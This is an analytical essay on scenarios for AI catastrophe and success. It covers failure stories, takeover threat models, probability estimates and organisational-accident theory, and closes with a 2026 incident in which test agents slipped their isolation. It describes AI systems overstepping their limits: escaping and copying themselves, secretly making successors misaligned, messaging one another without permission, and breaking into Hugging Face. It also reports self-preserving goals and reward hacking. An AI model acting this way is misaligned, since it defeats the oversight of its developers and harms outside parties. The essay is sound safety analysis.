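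The companies fail first. Their safeguards barely work on current systems, and they have no convincing evidence that these will work on superintelligent ones. They go ahead because each expects enormous rewards for being first and has to keep its investors happy so that they fund the next round of computing power. Legislatures fail next. Most voters dislike AI but worry mainly about their jobs, while politicians are proud of their national AI companies and afraid of overregulating them. Governments set up expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes, but give them little money and no strong mandate.

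The armed forces take AI more seriously, but they depend on the companies to explain it, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what. There is no plan for when the military should take over, and no emergency plan that would let the president break the deadlock. American and Chinese leaders each fear that the other country will reach superintelligence first.

Then five dangers grow at the same time: a war over AI, mass harm by a malicious group or state, a company too powerful for any government to control, a country in the same position, and an AI system that nobody controls. At least one of them ends in irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn doesn't say which. He finds this unsatisfying, because people would know what to work on if there were a single main cause.

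The situation may be a little more tractable than that, as some invented figures illustrate. If each danger independently has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Eliminating one danger reduces this to 34%, while halving all five reduces it to 23%. Anything that makes all five worse, such as the race itself, is therefore a better target than any one of them. The calculation assumes independence, but the dangers in Hobbhahn's story share causes, which strengthens the case for working on those causes.

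He doesn't identify the last point at which recovery is possible. On his premises, it falls between transformative AI and superintelligence, and no later than the decision to build superintelligent systems. One company can't make that decision for the others, but governments might have been able to if they had prepared.

### From job losses to a first strike

In the first three stories, institutions mostly do too little, but in Barak's hot mess scenario, a government acts decisively and makes things worse. He gives only the events in the table below. The other two columns are inferences from those events and the remedies he recommends.

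| What happens | Who fails | How people could still turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Many people lose their jobs, and the public blames AI | Governments that had prepared no cushion | Use the gains from growth to strengthen the safety net |
| Data-centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients | AI companies and planners | Build more, or keep some capacity for everyone else |
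| A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage | AI companies' monitoring and the security services | Repair the damage and close the gap that the attackers used |
| The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release | The executive | Narrow the ban to the danger that the attack revealed |
| The best models work only on AI research and national security, and one or two act in the outside world without authority | Legislatures, courts and the press, which can no longer see enough | Give outside overseers access, and strong AI models of their own |
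| China stops releasing open models and begins an intensive secret programme | Diplomats on both sides | Agree on limits that each side can verify |
| One side thinks it has a large but temporary advantage, and strikes first | Heads of government | Nothing after the strike |

Recovery is possible until just before the strike, but the last point at which it would be fairly easy comes three steps earlier, when the government decides how to respond to the attack. The damage is still limited, the public is paying attention, and officials have the power and the will to act, all of which B lacked in Karnofsky's story. But the officials choose a ban that pushes the most capable systems out of sight, and each government then has to guess what the other is building.

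Barak works at OpenAI and favours making powerful models widely available, so it is unsurprising that a restriction is central to his story. Someone more worried about misuse could start from the same attack and write a story in which the government did nothing and a second attack killed far more people. Barak does recognise a trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it, which matters when ranking safety work. He calls the chain of events a rough outline and thinks the transition will probably go well.

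### Versions that people could survive

None of the four stories describes a survivable failure. Christiano's and Karnofsky's end with AI systems in control. Hobbhahn's ends in an irreversible catastrophe, and Barak's stops at a first strike that nobody left in the story could undo. A writer who wants to study survivable failures therefore has to change what happens in Hobbhahn's and Barak's stories before the end.

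The easiest thing to change in *Catastrophe through Chaos* is the order of events. Governments could still change direction after a war or an engineered pandemic that killed millions, but a company, country or AI system that has seized control can prevent any correction. So in the survivable version, the war or pandemic, or a smaller accident, has to come early, before anyone can use AI to take over. Governments also have to respond differently. Hobbhahn assumes that no failure is ever bad enough to justify drastic action. An early disaster might change that, but leaders would have little time to invent a response, so they would need an emergency plan that somebody had already written.

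Barak's story would end differently if only its last step, the first strike, changed. He compares the atmosphere to the race for the hydrogen bomb after the Second World War, and neither side in that race launched a first strike. Striking is tempting in his story because the advantage looks large and temporary. Leaders would be more likely to hold back if they thought the other side could still retaliate, or if they expected their lead to last. The world would still have been through mass unemployment, a terrorist attack and an arms race, but governments could begin to repair the damage.

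An earlier change would be safer. If officials restricted only the capability that the terrorists had used, more of the most advanced work would stay in public view, and China would have less reason to fear a hidden programme. Barak prefers such narrow restrictions, but they depend on investigators quickly finding out how the attackers used AI, which may be hard while the public is demanding action.

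A few failure stories are survivable from the start. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 essay about institutions blundering with artificial superintelligence (ASI), prompted a reader to sketch one. AI systems become good at hacking but stay bad at writing secure code. Scams, viruses and buggy software make the internet nearly unusable, hidden flaws in software packages steal computing power, and chip production mostly stops. People go back to paper. The damage limits itself because advanced AI depends on many things working. But this only holds if AI stalls at a moderate level of skill, and most nearcasters assume it won't.

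### When harms interact

How well people recover from one disaster depends partly on what else they are dealing with. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales builds a threat model, meaning a systematic account of how a particular kind of disaster could happen, around this fact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes assumptions close to those of a nearcast. Many governments and companies hold power, change is fast but people can follow it with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. The model then consists of three claims:

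- **Harms:** AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- **Interaction:** together, these harms do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe:** the combined damage is enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

A hypothetical hospital shows how the second claim could be true. The hospital can treat 100 emergency patients a day. A disease outbreak would bring in 70 a day and a cyberattack on the power grid 60, so the hospital could cope with either alone. If both happened at once, 30 people a day would go without treatment, and all of that harm would come from the combination.

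Bales thinks the same could happen to a whole society, because some harms weaken its general ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can create unrest, especially among ambitious people who find no place in the elite and turn against it. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience. At its peaks, Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Wealthy people may not notice the harms or have much reason to act, since they can pay for private hospitals and live in gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. A writer can use these mechanisms to judge when a recovery point has disappeared. In Barak's story, for example, the government has to respond calmly to a terrorist attack when it is already facing angry voters and a shortage of computing power.

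Bales describes three routes from there to permanent disaster. A few people, companies or states might gain so much power that nobody could remove them. Competition might push every organisation to hand over more decisions to AI, until AI systems were shaping society and no group could stop using them without falling behind. Or AI systems might deliberately take over. He calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate. Kasirzadeh reached a similar view through systems analysis and a single imagined future, and Bales regards the two accounts as complementary.

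Bales's model leaves out the possibility that harms offset one another, which matters a great deal for recovery. He points out that a dramatic accident can lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he sets this possibility aside because he is studying cases where things go very badly. A nearcaster has to include it, because an accident can create the will to act as well as use up a society's capacity to respond. Which effect is larger may depend on how much spare capacity the society had.

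### When one AI has a plan

Other well-known failure stories follow a single AI system. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes one about an AI called Sable. As Barak summarises it, Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen it, and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

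In *AI 2027*, a more gradual scenario that Barak also summarises, each AI system in a series helps to build and align the next. The systems become more powerful and less trustworthy, until the fourth secretly makes the fifth even more misaligned. Barak finds this much more realistic than Sable, because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and places the systems in plausible companies and national-security institutions. He still thinks it is less likely than it once seemed, and expects people would see warning signs.

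The recovery points reflect this difference. Sable's story has essentially one, before the copies get out, and only the company can act on it. *AI 2027* has one each time people let a system build its successor, so managers and officials have several chances to refuse. The last comes before the fourth system starts work on the fifth.

The case for writing about a single cause is serious. It often rests on two ideas that Kasirzadeh sets out: a system can be very intelligent whatever its final goal is, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. If both are true, honest companies and alert regulators might delay the arrival of a system that is far more capable than every human institution combined and has goals that conflict with ours, but they couldn't defeat it once it was built. The job losses and political crises before then would make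 little difference to the outcome. A single cause also gives researchers a clear target, which Hobbhahn admits his own story lacks.

The disagreement depends largely on how long people have between AI that is roughly as capable as they are and AI that can overpower them. In a discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of the single-cause view by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one participant thought that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely and the analysis much more complicated. Another doubted that anyone could model that period with much confidence, and asked whether it was more valuable to improve the odds within it or to push for a pause. Christiano accepts part of the single-cause view. If progress is fast enough, he expects events to look more like the usual picture of a sudden takeover, with the same basic problems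 occurring inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

So institutions matter more the longer that period lasts. They probably matter a lot if it lasts six months to three years, as Hobbhahn assumes. If it lasted a day, nearly everything would depend on what the developer had done beforehand, though the state of society might still make some difference. Bales argues that a takeover is easier during a polycrisis, because people have already handed much power to AI systems and are less able to agree on a response. A less capable AI could then succeed, and a more cautious one might be willing to try.

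### Faults to check for

Writers of failure stories can easily add a villain where an incentive would be enough. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* suggests why so many scenarios have a brilliant one. Their writers seem to be answering sceptics who think competent people could stop a dangerous AI, so they make the people fairly competent and the AI extraordinary. This is a sensible way to win the argument, but it isn't a realistic picture of how institutions behave. The essay proposes duller failures, such as a minister telling a company to switch off its safety filters because they are hurting industry, or a company skipping an alignment technique that would raise its costs by 2%. Writers can test whether a story needs its villain by substituting a manager who has a deadline and checking whether the outcome changes.

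Readers can disagree about how competent a story's characters are. According to a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doesn't think the story's American government is competent. Writers can also overcorrect and make everyone an idiot. An official who ignores a warning for no reason is as convenient to the plot as an evil genius, and the reader learns nothing about what would have changed the decision.

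A story can also depend on too many steps, making it unlikely as a whole even if each step looks likely. Barak's chain has seven steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%. *Some conceptual highlights from disjunctive scenarios* recommends looking for several paths to a bad outcome, each sufficient on its own, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a particular set of details. Christiano writes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that removing almost any single factor from his account would still leave some risk.

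Barak's story passes that test in some places. The terrorist attack could still lead to a ban without the shortage of computing power. If there were no attack, the ban would need another cause, which an AI system that acted without authority might provide. Without the first strike, the story would have a dangerous arms race but no catastrophe. The writer should therefore put the most effort into making the strike believable, but Barak gives it two sentences.

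Finally, a story can be too vague to be proved wrong. If it involves many small problems combining in some unspecified way, almost any bad future will seem to confirm it. Hobbhahn's ending has this weakness, although his yearly forecasts of what AI will be able to do are specific enough to check. Christiano's story is even harder to test, since the people in it can't tell whether it is happening to them. *AI 2027* gives dates, so people can grade its predictions, as a later section describes.

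Making a story more specific can also make it rely more on coincidence, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Writers can manage this by being specific about the decisions and flexible about what triggers them. Barak's story, for example, might predict that after the first serious AI-assisted attack, whoever carries it out, Washington will restrict new models broadly and China will stop releasing open ones. If Washington responds with a narrow rule, or China keeps releasing open models, everyone can see which step of the story was wrong.

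## Writing the success story and estimating what extra effort is worth

A success story starts from the same premises as a failure story, but people avoid catastrophe. A nearcaster needs both, because it's impossible to tell from a failure story alone which mistakes mattered. In Karnofsky's failure story, two colleagues, A and B, argue over whether to stop. Managers spend too little on safety research, investigators work too slowly and governments refuse to hold back. People may not have to fix all of these failures to avoid catastrophe. If the writer can keep the slow investigators and still reach a good ending by a believable route, the world can tolerate that failure, at least when enough else goes well.

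Suppose spies steal the leading company's model in both stories. In the failure story, the theft takes a week, and a reckless government has the model before anyone has tested it properly. In the success story, it takes eight months, and by then the company has safe systems that help defend everyone else. The world needed only a delay of several months, which is much easier to achieve than perfect security.

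The rule against convenient decisions still applies. Nobody in the story should become wise just because the plot needs saving.

### When the people in charge choose well

Karnofsky's first two success stories both depend on a leading AI company and a monitoring body making many good choices. AI improves fairly gradually in one and in a jump in the other.

His analysis of Magma shows what the good choices might be. Before Magma has a powerful system it can trust, it works on alignment and security and makes deals with other developers to reduce the pressure to race. Once it has systems that are powerful and probably safe, it uses them for defence and further alignment research. If someone is still about to release a dangerous system, Magma and the monitoring body can urge governments to stop it, with cyberattacks or the threat of military force if necessary. Eventually the risk from misalignment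 becomes low, although people may still try to use the technology to seize power.

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann extended this nearcast to include an option few companies would like, which is letting a rival deploy its system first. Luck affects how well an AI system turns out, so the company that puts the most resources into safety won't always have the safest system. In their toy model, one company puts 1 unit of resources into alignment and another puts in 0.75. Luck can raise or lower each result by up to half a unit, and the value of the future rises with the square of the deployed system's alignment. In about 30% of cases, the first company would test its own system and then prefer that the second company deploy instead. The inputs are invented, but the example gives companies a reason to agree in advance to deploy whichever system looks best aligned.

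The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tells a much more detailed success story in *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the delay depends on a "hypothetical wise statesman president" who decides that the situation is getting out of control and proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but won't get that time on the current path. His median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

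The plan might fail even with wise leaders. One reader objected that a researcher could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling the big data centres much less useful. The reader wanted tight legal limits on sharing AI research. One of the scenario's creators replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and the plan already includes measures to slow work on algorithms.

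Stories like these give people something to aim for. Because so little goes wrong in them, they are less helpful for finding out how much can go wrong before the outcome is no longer good.

### When they mostly don't

In March 2023, Karnofsky sketched a version of the success story in which people act far less competently. He calls it "success without dignity", a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that humanity's chances were so poor that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". Karnofsky assumes that the communities and research fields devoted to preventing an AI takeover hardly grow in size or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover.

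The first stage is to build AI systems that are about as capable as people and safe to use. Karnofsky pictures developers training a model on a huge amount of human text, then adjusting it with human feedback, as Magma does. He thinks the result would probably be dangerous by default, but he doesn't think this is certain, because it depends on several open questions:

- How often can a system score better by deceiving or overpowering the people who judge it?
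- Does it learn the intended lesson, such as "do what the supervisor is hoping for", or an unintended one, such as "do whatever earns the most reward"?
- Do people check each step of its work, or only the result?
- Do capable systems naturally develop ambitious goals?

The answers could be favorable. Training on human text may teach a model what people mean by an instruction well enough that a little further training makes it act on that meaning. A system no smarter than its judges could have trouble fooling them, especially if the company runs even basic audits. Karnofsky also thinks simple countermeasures, such as training AI "watchdogs" to find faults in other systems, might work surprisingly well.

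One of his reasons for hope has weakened since 2023, when the most capable models had only a tiny amount of reward-based training and so had few opportunities to gain by deceiving anyone. He guessed correctly that developers would come to reward outcomes more. They now also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. Flattery is less likely to work on a computer check than on a human judge, but rewarding a model whenever its program passes a test can also reinforce ways of passing without doing the work.

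In the second stage, safe systems exist and people have to stop anyone from deploying dangerous ones. Developers will use the safe systems to help build more advanced AI, on which the old safety methods may not work. As the technology gets cheaper, careless or malicious people will also be able to build their own. AI can now do a great deal of safety research and monitoring, but developers can also use it to make AI more powerful.

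Karnofsky hopes safety research wouldn't have to keep up for long, because one big success could be enough. Researchers might find a cheap way to align AI that keeps working as systems improve. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls. Or AI might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain extremely capable systems. After any of these, misaligned systems might be rare compared with safe ones, and people could use that advantage to keep them rare. He concedes that a few misaligned systems might still cause a catastrophe.

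He expects all of this to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as he thinks most successful human ventures do, perhaps including the eradication of smallpox and the avoidance of nuclear war since 1945. Similarly, a bednet full of holes may still help, and the person sleeping under it may not get malaria.

The table applies this to some particular holes. The middle column draws on Karnofsky's arguments, and the last column is an inference from them.

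| Failure | How things could still go well | When it would probably be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods sometimes fail | Systems of roughly human ability seldom get away with deception | Systems far outstrip their supervisors before anyone has a safe one |
| Companies can get round safety standards | The standards still slow them down a little, and careless companies lose staff and customers | The most careless developer has all the staff and money it needs |
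| A determined thief can steal a model | The theft takes months, and the thief also needs the tools and methods for using it | The theft takes days, or the leader was only weeks ahead anyway |

The bednet comparison has a weakness. Mosquitoes find holes more or less by chance, so closing half the holes should prevent a good many bites. An intelligent opponent would search for a hole and need only one. The value of a patchy defence therefore depends on whether a misaligned AI system would find holes mainly by chance or by searching for them.

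A better than 10% chance is also a modest claim, which someone who put the chance of takeover at 85% could accept. Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof is on people who are nearly certain of a takeover, because it is a fairly specific event and his assumptions leave a lot of room for other futures. One reader thought this made a good outcome sound too much like the default. The reader argued that things would go well only with a radical change for the better, because the companies behind social media and modern processed food showed little foresight about the harm they would do, and people have never really controlled the direction of technology. Those examples are good evidence that AI will do serious harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm will be permanent, since people can still object to social media and try to fix it.

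### The case that luck won't be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the chances are far worse. In *The Problem*, which both reviewed, research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This contradicts Karnofsky less directly than it seems to, because the estimate might not cover one of the cases he counts as success without dignity, in which a clear demonstration of danger leads governments to clamp down.

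Karnofsky and Soares also differ on which outcome needs a particular set of things to happen. Karnofsky sees takeover that way, while Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, sees success that way. He thinks success requires people to overcome various technical, political and moral hurdles, though he allows that mastering the technical problems might in principle make up for failures elsewhere.

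The first dispute is about speed. Karnofsky's first stage needs a period when AI is about as capable as people, and the institute expects that period to be short. It cites the board game Go, in which AI went in a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Soares also warns of a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Safety methods that worked the day before could then stop working.

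Karnofsky finds a sudden jump plausible but has seen no reason to put its probability above 50%. He does expect rapid change, perhaps with only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable. A large workforce of AI researchers might still do a lot of safety work in those months. He suspects that AI research would mainly produce smarter systems, although more systems of human-level ability would be easier to keep aligned.

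Go is probably a poor guide to the speed of research. A program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment. The institute accepts that testing would slow a fast-thinking AI, but expects such an AI to find ways of needing fewer tests. So far, AI has gradually become more useful in research, and METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled in a year. That is fast but still leaves time to react, so the evidence favours Karnofsky's view for now, though it can't rule out a later jump.

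The dispute about ambitious aims is harder to settle. The institute argues that to complete long, difficult projects, a system must keep pursuing its target however often its plans go wrong, and that the same persistence would lead it to resist being switched off. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which constantly changes its tactics but always plays to win.

In late 2022, Soares made a related argument to Karnofsky, who summarised it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares thinks that training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, even research about alignment, would be dangerous by default. One reason that came up is that such research involves reflection. A commenter described spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical result before realising that it was false. A researcher in that position has to drop the old approach and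 work out what to do instead. An AI that examined its own goals in the same way might decide that it "really wants" something its developers never intended.

The same commenter on Karnofsky's summary thought research relied on this habit less than Soares believes, because most of the time goes into finding correct ideas among a vast number of possibilities. If so, developers might get a lot of useful research from systems that rarely reflect in this way. Karnofsky thinks AI could reach human-level ability without ambitious goals, since current training methods aren't clearly designed to produce them. But he isn't very sure of this, and could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view after thinking about it a lot more.

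Experience since then mildly supports Karnofsky. AI systems do much of the research work at AI companies, and Barak's impression is that their misbehaviour is mostly of the bounded kind. However, people still direct most of that work, and Soares worries about systems that could complete a difficult project without people.

The third objection is that attack may be much easier than defence, so a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if most systems were safe. The institute imagines an AI that prepares many ways of taking over and needs only one to succeed. Karnofsky replies that he sees little sign of such an imbalance in history. Capable people do sometimes want mass destruction, even if it would badly harm them too, but individuals who have done enormous damage have mostly done it by building a following or running a government. He also thinks a misaligned AI would be less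 likely to attack if it expected to lose in the end. And if safe systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, a fairly small number of surviving humans could be enough to stop the misaligned ones.

The historical argument isn't very strong, because none of those people could invent new weapons as quickly as an advanced AI might. Lifland thinks the balance probably favours attackers. The point about survivors also shows how little it takes to count as a success here, since humanity could avoid an AI takeover even if most people died. A nearcaster should therefore record how much damage a success story allows, as well as whether people remain in control.

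Karnofsky puts each of the three objections below 50%, but the combined chance of a takeover can still be high. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being right, they are independent, and any one of them is enough to cause a takeover. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.5³, or 12.5%, just above his 10%. They are probably linked, though, since a slower transition would give people time to study the aims of AI systems and strengthen their defences. That link makes it more likely that all three are wrong together, and it makes speed the most useful of the three to investigate.

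### How much a small improvement buys

Yudkowsky has described humanity as so far down the "logistic success curve" that doubling its chances would only take them from 0% to 0%. A logistic curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the bottom and top.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p ÷ (1 − p). Using the curve means assuming that a particular improvement, such as better security at AI companies, adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start. An improvement of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22. At a 50% chance of success, the odds rise from 1 to about 1.22, and the new probability is 1.22 ÷ 2.22, or about 55%.

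| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 28.9% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 |

The same piece of work raises the chance of success more than ten times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 2%. Karnofsky thinks the world is on the steep part of the curve, where every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security helps. People who think the chance is close to zero tend to look for a miracle instead, and try to buy time for one or support unusually brilliant thinkers. He suspects this view also suits people who would rather do theoretical research than deal with regulators and public relations.

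However, an average chance of success can mislead about where the world is on the curve. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that alignment is easy and people succeed 97% of the time, and a three-in-four chance that it is very hard and they succeed 1% of the time. The overall chance of success is 25%. An improvement of 0.2 adds about half a percentage point in the easy case and 0.2 points in the hard one, for an average gain of 0.3 points. If the chance were 25% however hard alignment turned out to be, the same improvement would add 3.9 points. Two people who agree on the overall odds can therefore disagree more than tenfold about the value of extra work.

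### Two estimates for Magma

Lifland leans towards the discouraging view that success depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and less on things people can control. He and Siegmann each estimated the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe, and how much difference doubling or halving the effort to reduce AI risk would make.

| | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 25% (10–50%) | 56% (42–78%) |
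| Relative shift in risk from a twofold change in effort | 3% (0.5–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |

Each range is a 90% confidence interval for what the person who gave it would believe after a few months of full-time thought. All the figures assume that Magma has at least six months to prepare and takes alignment fairly seriously. Lifland says he might be much more pessimistic without that assumption.

Part of the gap between 25% and 56% comes from Lifland and Siegmann's different views of what success requires. Lifland is more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values so good that people could safely hand it control of the future. Siegmann assumes, for simplicity, that it is enough for AI systems to try to do what people intend.

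Her estimate is easy to take apart. She gives a 10–60% chance that AI would meet this standard without months of special work. If it didn't, she gives a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants to help fix the problem. Magma would then succeed 50–90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them. The middle of each range gives:

0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61

That is a little above the 56% from her own model, which treats the ranges differently. More than half of the 61% comes from the first number, the chance that alignment needs no special work, and her range for that chance runs from unlikely to more likely than not.

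The figures for extra effort depend on how a relative shift is defined. Ordinarily, a 3% relative shift means 3% of the existing risk. Lifland estimates the risk at 75%, so a 3% shift would be 2.25 percentage points. Siegmann estimates it at 44%, so a 0.4% shift would be about 0.2 points. But in their worked example, where risk rises from 20% to 25%, they divide the 5-point increase by the initial 80% chance of success to get a 6.25% shift. On this definition, Lifland's shift is 3% of 25%, or 0.75 points, which is a third as large. Siegmann's is still about 0.2 points.

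They estimated the effect of losing half the people who work on AI risk, weighted by talent, rather than doubling the number, because they found the loss easier to imagine. The two effects may differ in size. If the best people are already working on the most promising problems, doubling the field would have a smaller effect than halving it.

Siegmann is more hopeful than Lifland about the outcome, and her 56% is close to the steepest part of the curve, yet she expects extra effort to achieve less. Her brief explanation is that AI risk probably isn't very fixable. Lifland raised his figure somewhat while working on the question because he came to think a lot of alignment work in the final months could make a difference. Even on the more generous reading, his figure is an improvement of only about 0.12 in log-odds, so the 0.2 in the earlier example would be a very good result from doubling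 the whole field.

Small reductions in risk can still be worth a great deal. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million lives in expectation. That figure assumes the nearcast's scenario, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a world like Magma's should reduce it to 1.6 million.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Each is one person's judgement, and the ranges for the effect of effort span a factor of twenty. Lifland and Siegmann warn that people will take stories like this one too seriously. Neither of their ranges goes below zero, so both leave out the possibility that extra effort makes matters worse, for example by speeding up AI development. Karnofsky thinks almost any attempt to help carries some risk of that kind.

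## Failures inside an AI company and the practices that answer them

The audits, monitors and security measures in a success story only help if a company keeps them working, usually while it is trying to finish its next model. Sociologists who studied accidents in nuclear power and spaceflight found that capable organisations can fail at this without anyone being stupid or malicious. Two of their ideas are especially useful to a nearcaster.

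### Normal accidents and normalised deviance

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that two features of some technologies turn small faults into disasters. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to intervene. In his view, a system with both will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

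One of Perrow's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water when the reactor needed more. Each decision made sense given what the operators could see. Perrow also warned that adding a safety device can backfire, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

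Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, did not share his pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior people stop the work. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can halt flight operations.

Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" describes how a group gradually comes to accept something that its own rules once excluded, because it has done no visible harm so far. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, although the design assumed there would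 be none. The shuttle had come back safely, so they worked out how much damage a seal could take and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules, so an investigator looking only for rule-breaking would have missed the cause. A nearcaster studying an AI company would do better to ask whether its staff would have accepted today's test result a year ago.

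### Why several safeguards can fail together

Suppose a company uses four safeguards for a dangerous test. It cuts the test off from the internet, runs a monitor on it, keeps staff on call to respond to alerts, and reviews any problem before restarting. If each safeguard fails in 10% of tests and the failures are independent, all four will fail in 0.1⁴ of tests, or one in 10,000.

In practice they could easily have a cause of failure in common. When a release date is close, perhaps nobody rechecks the isolation, the monitor doesn't yet cover the new test, on-call staff hesitate to interrupt a run, and the review takes an afternoon. If schedule pressure disables all four safeguards 5% of the time, the chance that they all fail is:

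0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 5.01%

This is about 500 times the earlier figure. If the company runs 20 such tests in a year, the chance that at least one has no working safeguard rises from 0.2% to 64%.

The same formula shows which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| Halve each safeguard's own failure rate | 5.00% |
| Add a fifth safeguard that schedule pressure also disables | 5.00% |
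| Make schedule pressure half as likely to disable them | 2.51% |
| Add a fifth safeguard that fails 20% of the time but that schedule pressure can't affect | 1.00% |

Improving the existing safeguards barely reduces the risk in this example, while a mediocre safeguard that doesn't depend on the schedule cuts it by four-fifths. That safeguard could be a rule that stops a test automatically, or a reviewer whose job has nothing to do with the release. The numbers are invented, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that shared causes of failure are a practical concern.

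### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

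OpenAI had switched off several safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do. It relied on isolation instead. But many tests used the same login to one internal server that supplied software packages. The agents found that they could use this server to leave each other messages and to get online. OpenAI's August technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
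|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get online and leave each other messages | An internal team notices both |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the server | After an alert, responders trace the activity to the test, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' activity | Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the server, block the known routes and resume testing |
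| 8 July | Agents get online again | Testing continues |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Testing continues |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19–21 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems, which triggers an alert | OpenAI stops the test, finds the link to Hugging Face and announces it |

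Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July, only eight days after the attack ended but about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents getting online.

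Much of this resembles the accidents Perrow described. The shared server connected tests that were meant to be separate, and the agents combined faults that looked minor on their own. Events also moved fast. OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach the internet again about 47 hours later.

Vaughan's idea fits the weeks before the attack. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, late June and early July, and each time the work carried on or soon resumed. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it in June. What the responders learned apparently didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart, so communication failed as much as standards did.

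The delay also affected the models. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and get online. OpenAI later found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during that training, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. Stopping in May might therefore have made the model less dangerous as well as preventing the attack.

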